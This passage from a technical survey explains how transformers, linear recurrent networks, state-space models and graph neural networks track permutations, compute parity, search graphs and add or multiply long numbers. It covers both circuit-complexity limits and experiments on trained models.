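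Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside trained language models to see which method they use. They trained two families of small transformers, Pythia and GPT-2, to give the order of the objects after each permutation in a list of 100. They generated a million lists for three objects and a million for five.

They tested the models in two ways. In one, they changed the first permutation in a list, then restored the model's internal vectors, up to some position in some layer, to their values for the original list. If the original answer came back, the restored vectors carried the information that determined it. In the other, they trained a linear classifier to read the current order, or only whether it was even or odd, from the vectors in each layer.

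In some models, the information about the first permutation was about twice as far along the list after each layer, as in the grouping method. The length of list for which the classifier could identify the correct order also grew exponentially with depth. Other models first computed whether the order was even or odd, which rules out half of the 120 orders. This takes only a few layers because it depends only on the number of odd permutations, and some of these models' early attention heads attended specifically to those. The models then used grouping to find the correct order among the remaining ones.

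Li and colleagues found no model that went through the list step by step, and none that used a constant-depth method, even for three objects, for which one exists. They caution that patterns like these are necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses a particular algorithm.

Both kinds of model were perfectly accurate up to a length close to the training length, beyond which accuracy fell steeply. Models that only grouped tended to stay accurate on longer lists. The main model's twelve layers would be enough for 4,096 permutations if each layer doubled the block size, so the number of layers does not explain the cutoff. Training therefore produced a grouping procedure fitted to lists of about 100 permutations.

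Which method a model learned depended partly on chance. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, and changing only the order of the training examples could change the outcome. Pythia models mostly learned plain grouping if they had already trained on ordinary text, and mostly learned the version with the even-odd step if they started from random weights. Li and colleagues could also get models to use the even-odd step by first training them to predict only whether the order was even or odd.

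### Linear recurrent networks and parity

A recurrent network has as many consecutive steps as the task needs, but it is slow to train because each step must wait for the one before. Linear recurrent networks avoid this. Their state changes by

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the input symbol, $A$ a matrix and $b$ a vector. Two such updates in a row amount to a single update of the same form, with matrix $A_2A_1$ and vector $A_2b_1 + b_2$. Computers can therefore group the steps in pairs, as with permutations, and process a whole sequence in logarithmic depth. State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, belong to this family.

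Many of them save more time with a diagonal $A$, which multiplies each number in the state by its own factor. Merrill and colleagues prove that these models lose the advantage of recurrence. With logarithmic precision, they are in TC0, like transformers, because threshold circuits of constant depth can multiply $n$ numbers as well as add them. The same holds for S4, which uses one fixed matrix at every step. These models can compose arbitrarily long sequences of five-object permutations only if TC0 equals NC1.

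Merrill and colleagues also trained networks to compose the 60 even permutations of five objects and to do two easier tasks with 60 states. A one-layer recurrent network with a non-linear update learned all three tasks at every sequence length they tried. So did a one-layer linear network whose $A$ could be any matrix and varied with the input. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences, even on one of the easier tasks, which is in TC0.

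At constant precision, many linear networks cannot even compute parity. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) proved this in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* for diagonal models whose factors are never negative, as in Mamba. On a string of ones, every step applies the same update, $h \to ah + b$. Since $a$ is not negative, $h$ can only move in one direction or stay put. At constant precision it eventually stops changing, but parity keeps alternating. The argument extends to any number of layers, since each layer eventually passes constant values to the next.

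If the factor $a$ can be negative, the state can equal the parity bit exactly, using $a=-1$ and $b=1$ for each input of one and $a=1$ and $b=0$ for each input of zero.

Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) point out in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* that the theorem also depends on the computer's arithmetic. It holds for floating-point numbers, but unsigned integers wrap around when they get too large, which lets the same design count modulo any even number. In eight-bit arithmetic, for example, 128 plus 128 is 0, so a number that grows by 128 each time the network reads a 1 alternates between 128 and 0.

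### Swaps as reflections

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, extended the parity result to matrices that are not diagonal. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches vectors in certain directions, and for a diagonal matrix the eigenvalues are its entries. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a linear network of constant precision cannot compute parity if all eigenvalues are real and none is negative. This covers DeltaNet, a linear network whose matrix is

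$$A = I - \beta\,kk^\top$$

where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged, $k$ is a vector of length 1 that depends on the input, and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. Its eigenvalues are 1 and $1-\beta$.

Letting $\beta$ go up to 2 repairs DeltaNet. At $\beta=2$ the matrix $I-\beta kk^\top$ is a reflection, and swapping two entries of a state is also a reflection. For example, take $k = (1, 0, -1, 0, 0)/\sqrt2$ and a state $h=(h_1,\dots,h_5)$. Then $2k(k^\top h)$ equals $(h_1-h_3)\cdot(1,0,-1,0,0)$, and subtracting it from $h$ gives $(h_3,h_2,h_1,h_4,h_5)$, which swaps entries 1 and 3. Any permutation of five objects takes at most four swaps, so a product of four reflections can represent it. With enough layers, networks built from such products can track every finite automaton at constant precision. They escape the TC0 limit because the matrices for different swaps, unlike diagonal matrices, do not generally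 commute.

More reflections per symbol take more time. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) makes the number of reflections a setting of the network, from one, as in DeltaNet, to enough to produce a matrix with no restrictions.

Grazzi and colleagues trained their networks on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths up to 256. With negative eigenvalues, both Mamba and DeltaNet solved parity perfectly in the best of three runs. Without them, both did no better than guessing. On permutations of five objects, a one-layer DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task fully if every command was a swap or no change. If commands could be any permutation, every model failed completely before length 30. A five-layer DeltaNet stayed accurate up to about 50 permutations when each permutation was spread over four symbols, so that one reflection per symbol could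 be enough. Mamba, whose matrix remains diagonal, did poorly on all the permutation tasks.

### A limit that needs no conjecture

Diagonal models can also use complex factors, which can rotate a number in the plane instead of only stretching or flipping it. Rotating by 120 degrees counts modulo 3, which real factors cannot do. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) determines exactly which sets of permutations such models can track at finite precision.

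With one layer, they can track only permutations that commute, meaning that their order does not matter. The proof considers each number in the state separately. If some input makes a number shrink towards a point, grow or drift, repeating that input destroys the number's information or makes it diverge, so the number cannot help to track a permutation. Every input must therefore rotate the number about a centre. If two inputs rotate it about different centres, repeating some sequence of inputs moves it a little further in the same direction each time, so it diverges. All the rotations must then share one centre, and such rotations commute.

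Each further layer can rotate in a direction that depends on the states below it. For three objects, two layers are enough. The number in the lower layer flips its sign at every swap, and the number in the upper layer turns by 120 degrees per rotation, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on that sign. In general, $k$ layers can track a set of permutations if and only if it is solvable and breaks down into $k$ commuting parts. The even permutations of five objects do not break down this way, so no diagonal model of any fixed depth can track them at finite precision. This limit has a full proof, unlike the one for transformers.

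Trained models fell short of these theoretical abilities. Shakerinava and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 permutations and looked for the greatest length, up to 1,000, at which accuracy stayed above 90%. Two-layer complex models did not reach 100 on three objects, although weights that solve the task exist. An ordinary one-layer recurrent network reached 1,000. A complex model that started close to the known solution learned the task and stayed correct on sequences at least four times longer than those in training. So training can reach the solution from nearby weights, but has difficulty getting near it from random weights.

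No model in this experiment learned to compose the even permutations of five objects. Even the recurrent network failed, although no theorem rules out its success and it had learned the task in Merrill and colleagues' experiments.

### Permutations written as code

These experiments all gave the networks the correct order after every permutation, which ordinary text does not provide. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents the task as records of a Python session. Some lines rearrange the values of five variables, and others print some of those values. The model trains by predicting the next piece of text, so it has to track the variables to predict what the program prints.

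Siems and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer, a standard DeltaNet and a DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues, each with fewer than 300 million weights. Training went through four stages of 15,000 records each, from 8 commands with a print after each one to 64 commands with a print after every eighth. On 128 commands with a print after every sixteenth, only the DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues tracked the variables reliably, in all five runs. The ordinary transformer never learned the task. They also tried a pretrained transformer, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights. It could follow swaps when prints were frequent but not when they became rarer, and it did not learn to follow arbitrary permutations.

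The successful network used the mechanism the theory describes. One head in layer 12 consistently set $\beta$ to 2, the value that gives an exact reflection. When Siems and colleagues reduced $\beta$ in that head, accuracy fell sharply. Reducing it in any other head in that layer made no difference.

Real programs are harder to track because the code often doesn't determine which change took place. Suppose a program swaps two variables only if a random number is below 0.5. The model must then keep probabilities for the possible orders and rescale them whenever a printed value rules some out. Rescaling is not a linear operation. Siems and colleagues construct sequences in which, without rescaling, a probability halves repeatedly, and a 32-bit number reaches zero after about 150 halvings. They show this for two natural ways of storing the probabilities, and do not prove that every linear network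 must fail.

### Feeding results back

A non-linear update does not have this weakness, but it cannot use the grouping trick, so training has to process the sequence step by step. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, therefore suggest using such layers sparingly. Their non-linear layer tracked permutations of three objects perfectly on sequences longer than those in training. Tracking three objects is a weaker test than tracking five, because the three-object task is in TC0. In larger language models, replacing a single recurrent layer with theirs gave most of the benefit and slowed training only slightly.

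Transformers can also perform more consecutive steps if results from the last layer return to the first. Normally these results return only through the text the model writes. LIFT, the model introduced in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026), also passes its probabilities for the next symbol to the first layer at the next position. It therefore runs all its layers at one position before starting the next, as in a recurrent network.

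To keep training parallel, Tirosh and colleagues take the probabilities for all positions from a second model, the teacher. They tested this on five-object permutations with two-layer networks of about two million weights, trained on lists of up to 16 permutations. The table gives the results on 2,000 new lists per length, averaged over three runs. Random guessing would be right once in 120 tries.

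| Network | Result |
|---|---|
| Transformer, trained eight times as long as the parallel LIFT models | Solves up to 6 permutations; no better than chance from 12 on |
| LIFT, trained step by step | Solves every length up to 16 |
| LIFT, trained in parallel with the step-by-step LIFT as teacher | Solves every length up to 16; 96% at 32 and 65% at 64 |
| LIFT, trained in parallel with the transformer as teacher | Solves up to 12 permutations; about half of the lists at 16; fails beyond |

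The last row is surprising because its teacher gets only 3% of lists of 12 permutations right. LIFT can still use this teacher's output because the teacher is reliable on the shortest lists and the feedback lets the student build on earlier results. Even with the better teacher, accuracy falls to 65% at four times the training length, so the network has learned a step that it can repeat many times, but not without errors.

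## Finding a path in a graph

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines between some of them, called edges. Reachability is the question of whether a path along the edges leads from one vertex to another. It comes up in route planning, network security, and logical deduction, where each fact is a vertex and each rule "if A then B" is an edge.

Suppose a graph has seven vertices, A to G, and the edges A–B, A–C, B–D, C–D, D–E and F–G. Breadth-first search finds every vertex reachable from A. It keeps a queue of vertices it has reached but not yet examined. At each step it removes the first vertex from the queue and adds that vertex's neighbours to the end, except those it has already reached.

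| Step | Vertex examined | Newly reached | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C | B, C |
| 2 | B | D | C, D |
| 3 | C | none | D |
| 4 | D | E | E |
| 5 | E | none | empty |

Paths therefore lead from A to B, C, D and E, but not to F or G. The search examines each edge at most twice, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. It also needs one mark per vertex to record which vertices it has visited, and in a large enough graph these marks don't fit in the fixed-size state of a recurrent network. A transformer has room for the marks but takes too few consecutive steps. On a chain of 1,000 vertices, breadth-first search takes 999 rounds to get from one end to the other, even if it examines all vertices at the same distance in parallel.

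### Squaring the table of connections

A parallel method needs far fewer rounds. Let $R$ be a table with a row and a column for each vertex, where $R_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are neighbours or the same vertex, and 0 otherwise. One round replaces every entry at once:

$$R'_{ij} = 1 \quad\text{if } R_{ik} = R_{kj} = 1 \text{ for some vertex } k$$

This is the square of the matrix $R$, with AND in place of multiplication and OR in place of addition. In the example, row A begins with ones for A, B and C. The first squaring adds D. The second adds E, because A now connects to D, and D connects to E. Further squarings change nothing.

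Each squaring of the matrix joins two stretches of path, which doubles the distance the matrix covers. Cubing it joins three stretches and triples the distance.

| Rounds | Distance covered by breadth-first search | By squaring | By cubing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 243 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 |

Squaring takes fewer consecutive steps but does more work in total, like grouping permutations in pairs. Each round checks every combination of $i$, $j$ and $k$, which is a billion combinations for 1,000 vertices.

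### How many layers a large graph needs

Composing permutations is a special case of reachability. Given five balls and a list of commands that move them, the graph has five vertices for each moment, one per position. An edge joins position $i$ before a command to position $j$ after it if the command moves the ball from $i$ to $j$. These edges form five separate chains, each leading from a ball's first position to its last. A network that solved reachability on all graphs could therefore compose permutations of five objects, which no fixed-size transformer can do in a single pass unless TC0 equals NC1.

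Reachability, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one node to another, is probably harder still. In graphs with one-way edges, it is among the hardest problems in NL, which contains L and consists of the problems a program with logarithmic memory can solve if it is allowed to guess. If a fixed-size transformer could solve it, TC0 would equal NL. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, so it remains possible that one can.

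If the number of layers may grow, very slow growth is enough. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) constructs a transformer that squares the table, reusing the same two layers for every round. Its input is the table's $n^2$ entries, the start and goal vertices, and $n^3$ blank symbols that serve as workspace, one for each combination $(i,k,j)$.

In the first of the two layers, each blank looks up the entries $(i,k)$ and $(k,j)$ and stores a 1 if both are 1. In the second layer, each entry $(i,j)$ attends to all its blanks and becomes 1 if any of them holds a 1. The 17 layers at the start mainly compute which entry or combination each position stands for, and one layer at the end outputs the answer.

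A graph with $n$ vertices thus takes $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that a transformer with $d$ layers can handle all graphs with up to

$$2^{(d-20)/2}$$

vertices. For $d = 40$ this is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The formula leaves a margin for rounding, and counting the layers directly gives 2,048, since $18 + 2 \cdot 11 = 40$.

By the direct count, the 80 layers of the largest Llama 3.1 model that Merrill and Sabharwal mention are enough for a graph with 2.1 billion vertices. They call this limit practically unbounded, which is true of the depth but not of the workspace, because a graph of that size needs about $10^{28}$ blanks. Even the 128-vertex graphs that 32 layers can handle need two million blanks.

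Merrill and Sabharwal tested how the required depth grows with sequence length, using permutations of five objects, not graphs. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences and recorded the greatest length at which the best run was at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers. With six layers, each doubling of the width added only about seven permutations to the length, and a width of 1,024 was enough for about 30.

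Logarithmic depth can also be derived without circuits. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) compares a transformer to a group of computers that each hold part of the input and exchange messages in rounds. Between rounds, each computer can calculate anything, but its memory is much smaller than the input. The paper proves that each model can simulate the other with about as many layers as rounds, if the transformer's width can grow as a small power of the input length. Known parallel algorithms therefore give transformers that find the connected parts of a graph with a number of layers proportional to $\log D$, where $D$ is the greatest distance between two nodes in the same part.

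The comparison also implies a limit on transformers, provided a conjecture about computers is true. The conjecture is that telling one ring of $n$ vertices from two rings of $n/2$ takes a number of rounds proportional to $\log n$ when each computer's memory grows more slowly than some power $n^{\delta}$ with $\delta$ below 1. A transformer of similarly limited width would then need logarithmic depth, however powerful its feed-forward networks are.

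This conjecture is a stronger assumption than the one behind the circuit argument. A computer that can hold $n^{\delta}$ bits can evaluate $\delta \log_2 n$ levels of two-input gates in one round, because a gate at that height depends on at most $n^{\delta}$ bits. Every problem in NC1 therefore takes a constant number of rounds, so the conjecture implies that the ring problem is outside NC1. *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) points out that proving some problem in P needs more than a constant number of rounds would separate P from NC1, and nobody has proved that separation.

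The limit also disappears if the width can grow in proportion to $n$. The two rings have only $n$ edges, so one layer can collect all of them in a single vector. Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025) use this in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* to solve the problem with two layers at any $n$. Their proof assumes that the feed-forward network can compute any function. This network does the whole search, and it has to grow with the graph.

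### Matrix powers or a count of neighbours

These constructions show that suitable weights exist. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2026), Ye, Fu and colleagues studied whether training finds them. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices, in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. The networks received a table of the edges and had to predict which pairs of vertices were connected by a path. They got almost every new random graph entirely right, but almost none of the graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices, or of two groups of ten in which every vertex is joined to every other. Adding layers and searching extensively over training settings did not help.

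To explain this, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer without feed-forward networks. Each layer appends its result to the vectors already there instead of adding it, and the attention scores pass through a ReLU instead of a softmax. If the weights are identity matrices, a layer computes

$$\tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h h^\top)\,h$$

where $h$ holds one row per vertex. The product contains three copies of $h$, so if $h$ is the table of connections, the layer cubes it. A network with $L$ layers therefore covers distances up to $3^L$.

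For $L = 2$ layers, the distance limit $3^L$ is 9. On a chain, vertex 1 starts with information about vertex 2, has information about vertex 4 after one layer and about vertex 10 after two, but cannot get information about vertex 11, at distance 10. Ye and colleagues prove that this limit is exact if no weight is negative. For any such weights, the network fails on some graph with a longest distance of $3^L + 1$, if there are enough vertices (23 for two layers). The weights might let information travel further by marking some unconnected pair as connected. But without negative weights, later layers cannot cancel this mark, so the network fails on a graph that contains both the pair and a long path.

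Trained networks had the same limit even though Ye and colleagues allowed negative weights. Two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate on pairs of nodes up to distance 9, and three-layer networks up to distance 27, but both were unreliable beyond that. An ordinary two-layer transformer also reached only distance 9. However, a wide enough two-layer transformer with a strong feed-forward network can identify rings of any size, so the limit does not apply to all two-layer transformers.

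The two chains of ten vertices have a longest distance of exactly 9, so two layers are enough for them in principle. The networks failed because they had learned something else. If relabelling the vertices makes no difference to what a layer does, its weights split into two parts:

$$W = A \otimes I + B \otimes J$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $J$ is a matrix of ones, and $A$ and $B$ are small matrices that set the weight of each part. The part with $I$ combines information only between vertices with common neighbours, and over several layers it computes powers of the table. The part with $J$ uses only how many neighbours each vertex has, not which vertices they are. It multiplies the two vertices' neighbour counts, and a larger product makes the network more likely to predict that they are connected.

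In the seven-vertex example, where each vertex counts as its own neighbour, B has three neighbours and D has four, so their product is 12, and they are connected. F and G have two each, so their product is 4, and they are connected too. E and F have the same product, but no path joins them. On sparse random graphs the shortcut works fairly well, because vertices with many neighbours usually belong to the same large part of the graph. In two separate groups of ten, all products are equally high, so they can't be used to tell which pairs are connected.

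Ye and colleagues found that training goes through two phases. Early on, both parts grow, since both help with easy pairs. In a one-layer network trained on eight-vertex graphs, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, the outcome depends on the training data. Unconnected pairs weaken the neighbour count, because it marks many of them as connected. Connected pairs more than $3^L$ apart strengthen it, because matrix powers cannot reach them and only the neighbour count can raise their score. If the data contain many such pairs, the neighbour-count shortcut dominates.

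This suggests removing from the training data the graphs that the network is too shallow to solve. When Ye and colleagues trained the one-layer network only on graphs with distances up to 3, the algorithmic part took up nearly all of the weights. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained only on graphs with distances up to 9 was correct on the two chains and did better on the two groups. Including a few graphs beyond the limit did no harm as long as the algorithmic part made up more than about 90% of the weights. Removing too many graphs was harmful, since one-layer networks trained only on distances up to 2 solved chains of two vertices but not chains of three.

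The repair does not make the networks exact. They now work on other shapes of graph, but the maximum distance they can handle is still $3^L$. Their input vectors also have one entry per vertex, so a network for 20 vertices cannot take a graph with 21 as input.

### Running the same layer more often

If a trained layer cubes the table, running it more often should extend the distance without any new weights. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, show that this works only up to a point. They analyse a single attention layer, without softmax or feed-forward network, that repeats $K$ times in training and $T$ times in testing. After $t$ repetitions its table is

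$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\,\big(P^{3^t} - E\big)$$

where every entry of $E$ is $1/n$ and $P$ is a version of the table of connections whose rows add up to one. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, each repetition cubes the table perfectly. But training on paths that $K$ repetitions do not fully resolve gives a $\gamma$ slightly below 1, because mixing in some of $E$ reduces the remaining error. The matrix $E$ treats all pairs alike, so it makes unconnected vertices look connected.

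Suppose that, after training with $K = 3$, the factor in front of the bracket is 0.99. The exponent grows from 13 at three repetitions to 364 at six and 3,280 at eight, so the factor falls to 0.75 at six and 0.08 at eight. At nine it is 0.0005, and the output retains almost no information about the graph. This fits an experiment by Yang and colleagues, who trained a layer with three repetitions on chains of four vertices and tested it on two chains of 16. The layer gave the right answer for every pair with six repetitions, but it missed connections with fewer and reported connections that did not exist with more.

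More repetitions in training bring $\gamma$ closer to 1 but make training harder. Starting from $\gamma = 0.96$, the factor is 0.2 for $K = 4$ and less than a millionth for $K = 6$. At $K = 6$ the error therefore hardly depends on the graph and provides no useful signal for training. From this start, networks with up to four repetitions reached the best solution, while those with six or eight stayed at their initial values. Starting with $\gamma$ closer to 1 solved the problem.

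Unlike Wei's cellular automaton for parity, Yang and colleagues' layer does not round its results after each step, so an error too small to matter in training grows with every repetition.

### Learning to search

The networks described so far classify pairs of vertices. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, gave small transformers a harder task. The input is a list of one-way edges, a start and a goal, and the network must output the next vertex on a path to the goal. If the start has several outgoing edges, the network must search far enough ahead to determine which one leads to the goal.

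Here too, performance depended on the training data. In ordinary random graphs the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a six-layer network trained on 883 million such examples did badly when it had to look five steps ahead. Saparov and colleagues generated graphs in which all look-ahead distances were equally common and simple shortcuts did not work. A network trained on these was nearly perfect on every kind of test graph with up to 41 vertices. When they limited the look-ahead in training to 12 steps, the network could also look 13 and 14 steps ahead, but no further.

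The researchers then examined how the successful networks worked by changing individual attention weights and input symbols. Each vertex's vector held the set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer merged the sets of two vertices. This is a form of matrix squaring, in which the sets can double in size at each layer. The networks often merged smaller sets than they could have, because they had more layers than the training graphs required. This explains why they did not work at distances much greater than those they were trained on.

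As the graphs grew, the share of eight-layer networks that learned the task, out of 14 runs, fell towards zero. For graphs with 31 vertices, larger networks did not need less training. Letting the networks write out the search step by step reduced the number of layers they needed, but training still became harder as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues conclude that larger models trained in the standard way will not learn to search. This is a large extrapolation from networks with one attention head per layer, and they say that much larger models or gradually increasing the difficulty might succeed.

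How well a transformer learns connectivity depends on the graph's shape as well as its size. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids, but on separate chains the test error kept rising. In a grid, a few coordinates per vertex are enough to tell which vertices are connected, while separate chains have no such simple description. The permutation task, written as a graph, is also a set of separate chains, so these graphs are hard in theory too.

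A result from November 2026 is more favourable to training. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, study depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can and goes back a step at a dead end. The transformer writes one vertex at a time and rereads the vertices it has already written, so it only has to choose the next move.

A network needs only two layers to search a graph for a path. In the prompt, the two ends of an edge are separate symbols. The first layer copies each edge's starting vertex to the symbol for its end. In the second layer, one head gives a high score to every vertex that an edge reaches from the current one, then subtracts that score from vertices already visited. Another head gives a lower score to the vertex the search came from. The network therefore moves to an unvisited vertex if it can reach one and goes back otherwise.

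In a one-layer transformer, the last position cannot look up an edge's end by its start, so it has to receive the whole list of edges. The product of heads, width and precision must therefore grow in proportion to $N^2$ for $N$ vertices. With two layers, $N \log N is enough. Ma and Sojoudi prove the one-layer lower bound without relying on a conjecture, using the same kind of message-passing argument used to prove limits on counting in one-layer transformers.

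Further layers let the network look ahead. With $k$ layers, where $k$ is at least 3, it can check whether a neighbour leads to the goal within a horizon of

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps from the current vertex, which is 2 steps for three layers, 5 for five and 129 for ten. In the seven-vertex example, a plain depth-first search from A to E that takes neighbours in alphabetical order visits A, B, D, C, D, E. With a horizon of two steps, it sees at D that E is the goal and skips C, so it takes three moves instead of five.

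Depth does not shorten every search. The network takes the first neighbour that leads to the goal within the horizon, even if another neighbour is closer to it. If the goal is beyond the horizon, the added depth does not guide the search.

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training finds the two-layer solution. They train on a single small graph with its vertices relabelled in every possible way, and the error goes to zero on all graphs with $N$ vertices as training continues. In an experiment with $N = 16$, the network eventually chose correctly in all 64,325 situations from 300 random graphs. The proof assumes that the first layer is set by hand and that only the second layer's attention scores are trained, from a chosen starting point. It therefore does not contradict Saparov and colleagues, who trained whole networks from random weights. The network's width also grows with $N$, so a larger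 graph needs a new network.

### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network takes its structure from the input graph. Each vertex has a vector, and in every layer it receives messages from its neighbours, adds them up and updates its vector. All vertices use the same small network, so the number of weights does not depend on the size of the graph.

If the vertices carry no labels, a message-passing network cannot always determine whether a graph is connected. Every vertex has two neighbours both in a ring of six vertices and in a pair of separate triangles. All vertices start with the same vector and receive the same messages, so their vectors stay identical after any number of layers. The network therefore gives both graphs the same answer, although only the ring is connected. It also gives the same answer for any two graphs that have the same number of vertices and in which every vertex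 has the same number of neighbours.

Marking the start vertex is enough for reachability, because each layer can pass the mark to neighbouring vertices. But the mark moves only one edge per layer, so a network with $d$ layers misses every vertex more than $d$ edges from the start. The proof of this limit doesn't rely on a conjecture, unlike the proof for transformers, where attention connects all positions directly.

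Depth is not the only obstacle. Loukas (2019), in *What graph neural networks cannot learn*, gives every vertex a unique label and lets each layer compute any function of what it receives. Such networks can carry out any algorithm if they are deep and wide enough. But messages of limited width can only carry so much information along the edges. Using earlier results on networks of computers, Loukas proves that finding shortest paths, or checking whether a marked set of edges is connected, requires

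$$d\sqrt{w} \;\ge\; c\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\log n}$$

for depth $d$, width $w$ and some constant $c$. With constant depth, the width must therefore grow almost in proportion to $n$, and with constant width, the depth must grow almost like $\sqrt{n}$. A fixed-size network fails on some graph once $n$ is large enough, though the bound concerns the worst case and does not describe typical graphs.

Because the rule for each vertex is so simple, researchers have tried training a network to apply the rule once, then repeating that network as often as the graph requires. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (2019), Veličković, Ying and colleagues trained networks to imitate the individual steps of breadth-first search and of Bellman–Ford, a shortest-path algorithm. Networks that took the maximum of the incoming messages did best. Breadth-first search can also be written as a maximum. If reached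 vertices are marked 1 and the others 0, a vertex becomes 1 when any of its neighbours is 1.

Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* that training can produce a system that, with high probability, runs breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman–Ford without a mistake. They train many networks on the instructions for a single vertex, written in bits, and average their outputs. They run this average on every vertex of a graph and round the results to 0 or 1 before each exchange of messages, so that small errors cannot build up.

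The guarantee covers infinitely wide networks and graphs in which no vertex has more than $D$ neighbours. The number of neighbours is limited because each vertex writes its message into one of $D^2+1$ slots, which keeps messages from different neighbours separate, and a vector of fixed length has a limited number of slots. Some of the algorithms also need a limit on the number of vertices. The number of networks to average grows with the logarithm of the graph's size, which is still far slower than the growth of a network that reads the whole table of connections at once.

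## Adding and multiplying long numbers

Schoolbook addition works column by column from right to left, and each column passes on a carry of 0 or 1. In 999 + 1, the units column gives 10, so the method writes 0 and carries 1. The tens and hundreds columns each add 9 + 0 + 1, which is also 10, so the carry reaches the thousands column and the answer is 1000. Changing the second number from 1 to 0 changes every digit of the answer, from 1000 to 0999.

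Adding two numbers column by column requires remembering only whether there is a carry. A finite automaton with two states can do this, so a recurrent network that receives the digits in pairs, units first, can add numbers of any length exactly. If the whole first number comes before the second, as in ordinary writing, the network has to store the first number, and a long enough number does not fit in its fixed-size state.

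Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds up the products that have the same place value. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits, counted from the right starting at 0, the calculation for column $k$ is

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat c_k / 10 \rfloor$$

where $r_k$ is the carry and the last digit of $\hat c_k$ is the digit of the answer. For 12 × 34, the products in the three columns add up to 8, 10 and 3. The method writes 8, then 0 with a carry of 1, then 4, which gives 408. Two numbers of 1,000 digits have a million digit products, and the middle column alone adds up 1,000 of them.

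### Finding every carry at once

A column affects the carry in one of three ways. If its two digits add up to 10 or more, it sends out a 1 whatever the incoming carry is. If they add up to 8 or less, it sends out a 0. If they add up to exactly 9, it passes on the incoming carry. The table shows this for 27,358 + 12,645.

| | Ten-thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
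| Digits | 2 + 1 | 7 + 2 | 3 + 6 | 5 + 4 | 8 + 5 |
| Column sum | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Outgoing carry | 0 | same as incoming | same as incoming | same as incoming | 1 |
| Incoming carry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit of the answer | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The carry into a column is 1 exactly when some column further right generates a carry and every column in between passes it on. Hardware designers use this rule, called carry look-ahead, to avoid waiting for carries to move through the columns one at a time. For each column, one AND gate checks each possible starting column, and one OR gate combines the results. Adding 1,000-digit numbers this way takes about 500,000 AND gates, but the number of layers is the same at every length, so addition is in AC0. Composing permutations is harder because every command affects the final result, whereas a column that sets the carry stops the columns to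 its right from affecting those to its left.

A transformer with hard attention can use the same rule in two layers if its position codes mark the place value of each digit. In the first layer, each position copies the matching digit from the other number and adds it to its own to get the column sum. In the second layer, each column copies the sum from the nearest column to its right whose sum is not 9, and the incoming carry is 1 if the copied sum is 10 or more.

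Constant-depth circuits can add multi-digit numbers even without majority gates, so Yuan and colleagues are wrong to list multi-digit addition among the things a transformer with a constant number of layers cannot compute.

### Multiplying in constant depth

Products of single digits are easy to compute, so multiplication comes down to adding many numbers at once. Adding each column separately reduces these numbers to two. For 789 + 456 + 878, the columns add up to 19, 20 and 23. The last digits of these sums form the number 903. The first digits, moved one place to the left, form 1220. Adding 903 and 1220 gives the answer, 2123.

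With one-digit columns this works for up to 11 numbers, because no column sum then exceeds 99. Three-digit columns are enough for 1,001 numbers, and the column width needed for $n$ numbers grows only like $\log n$. Threshold circuits of constant depth can compute all the column sums in parallel, and carry look-ahead then adds the two remaining numbers. Multiplication is therefore in TC0. William Hesse, Eric Allender and David Mix Barrington proved in 2002 that division is also in TC0.

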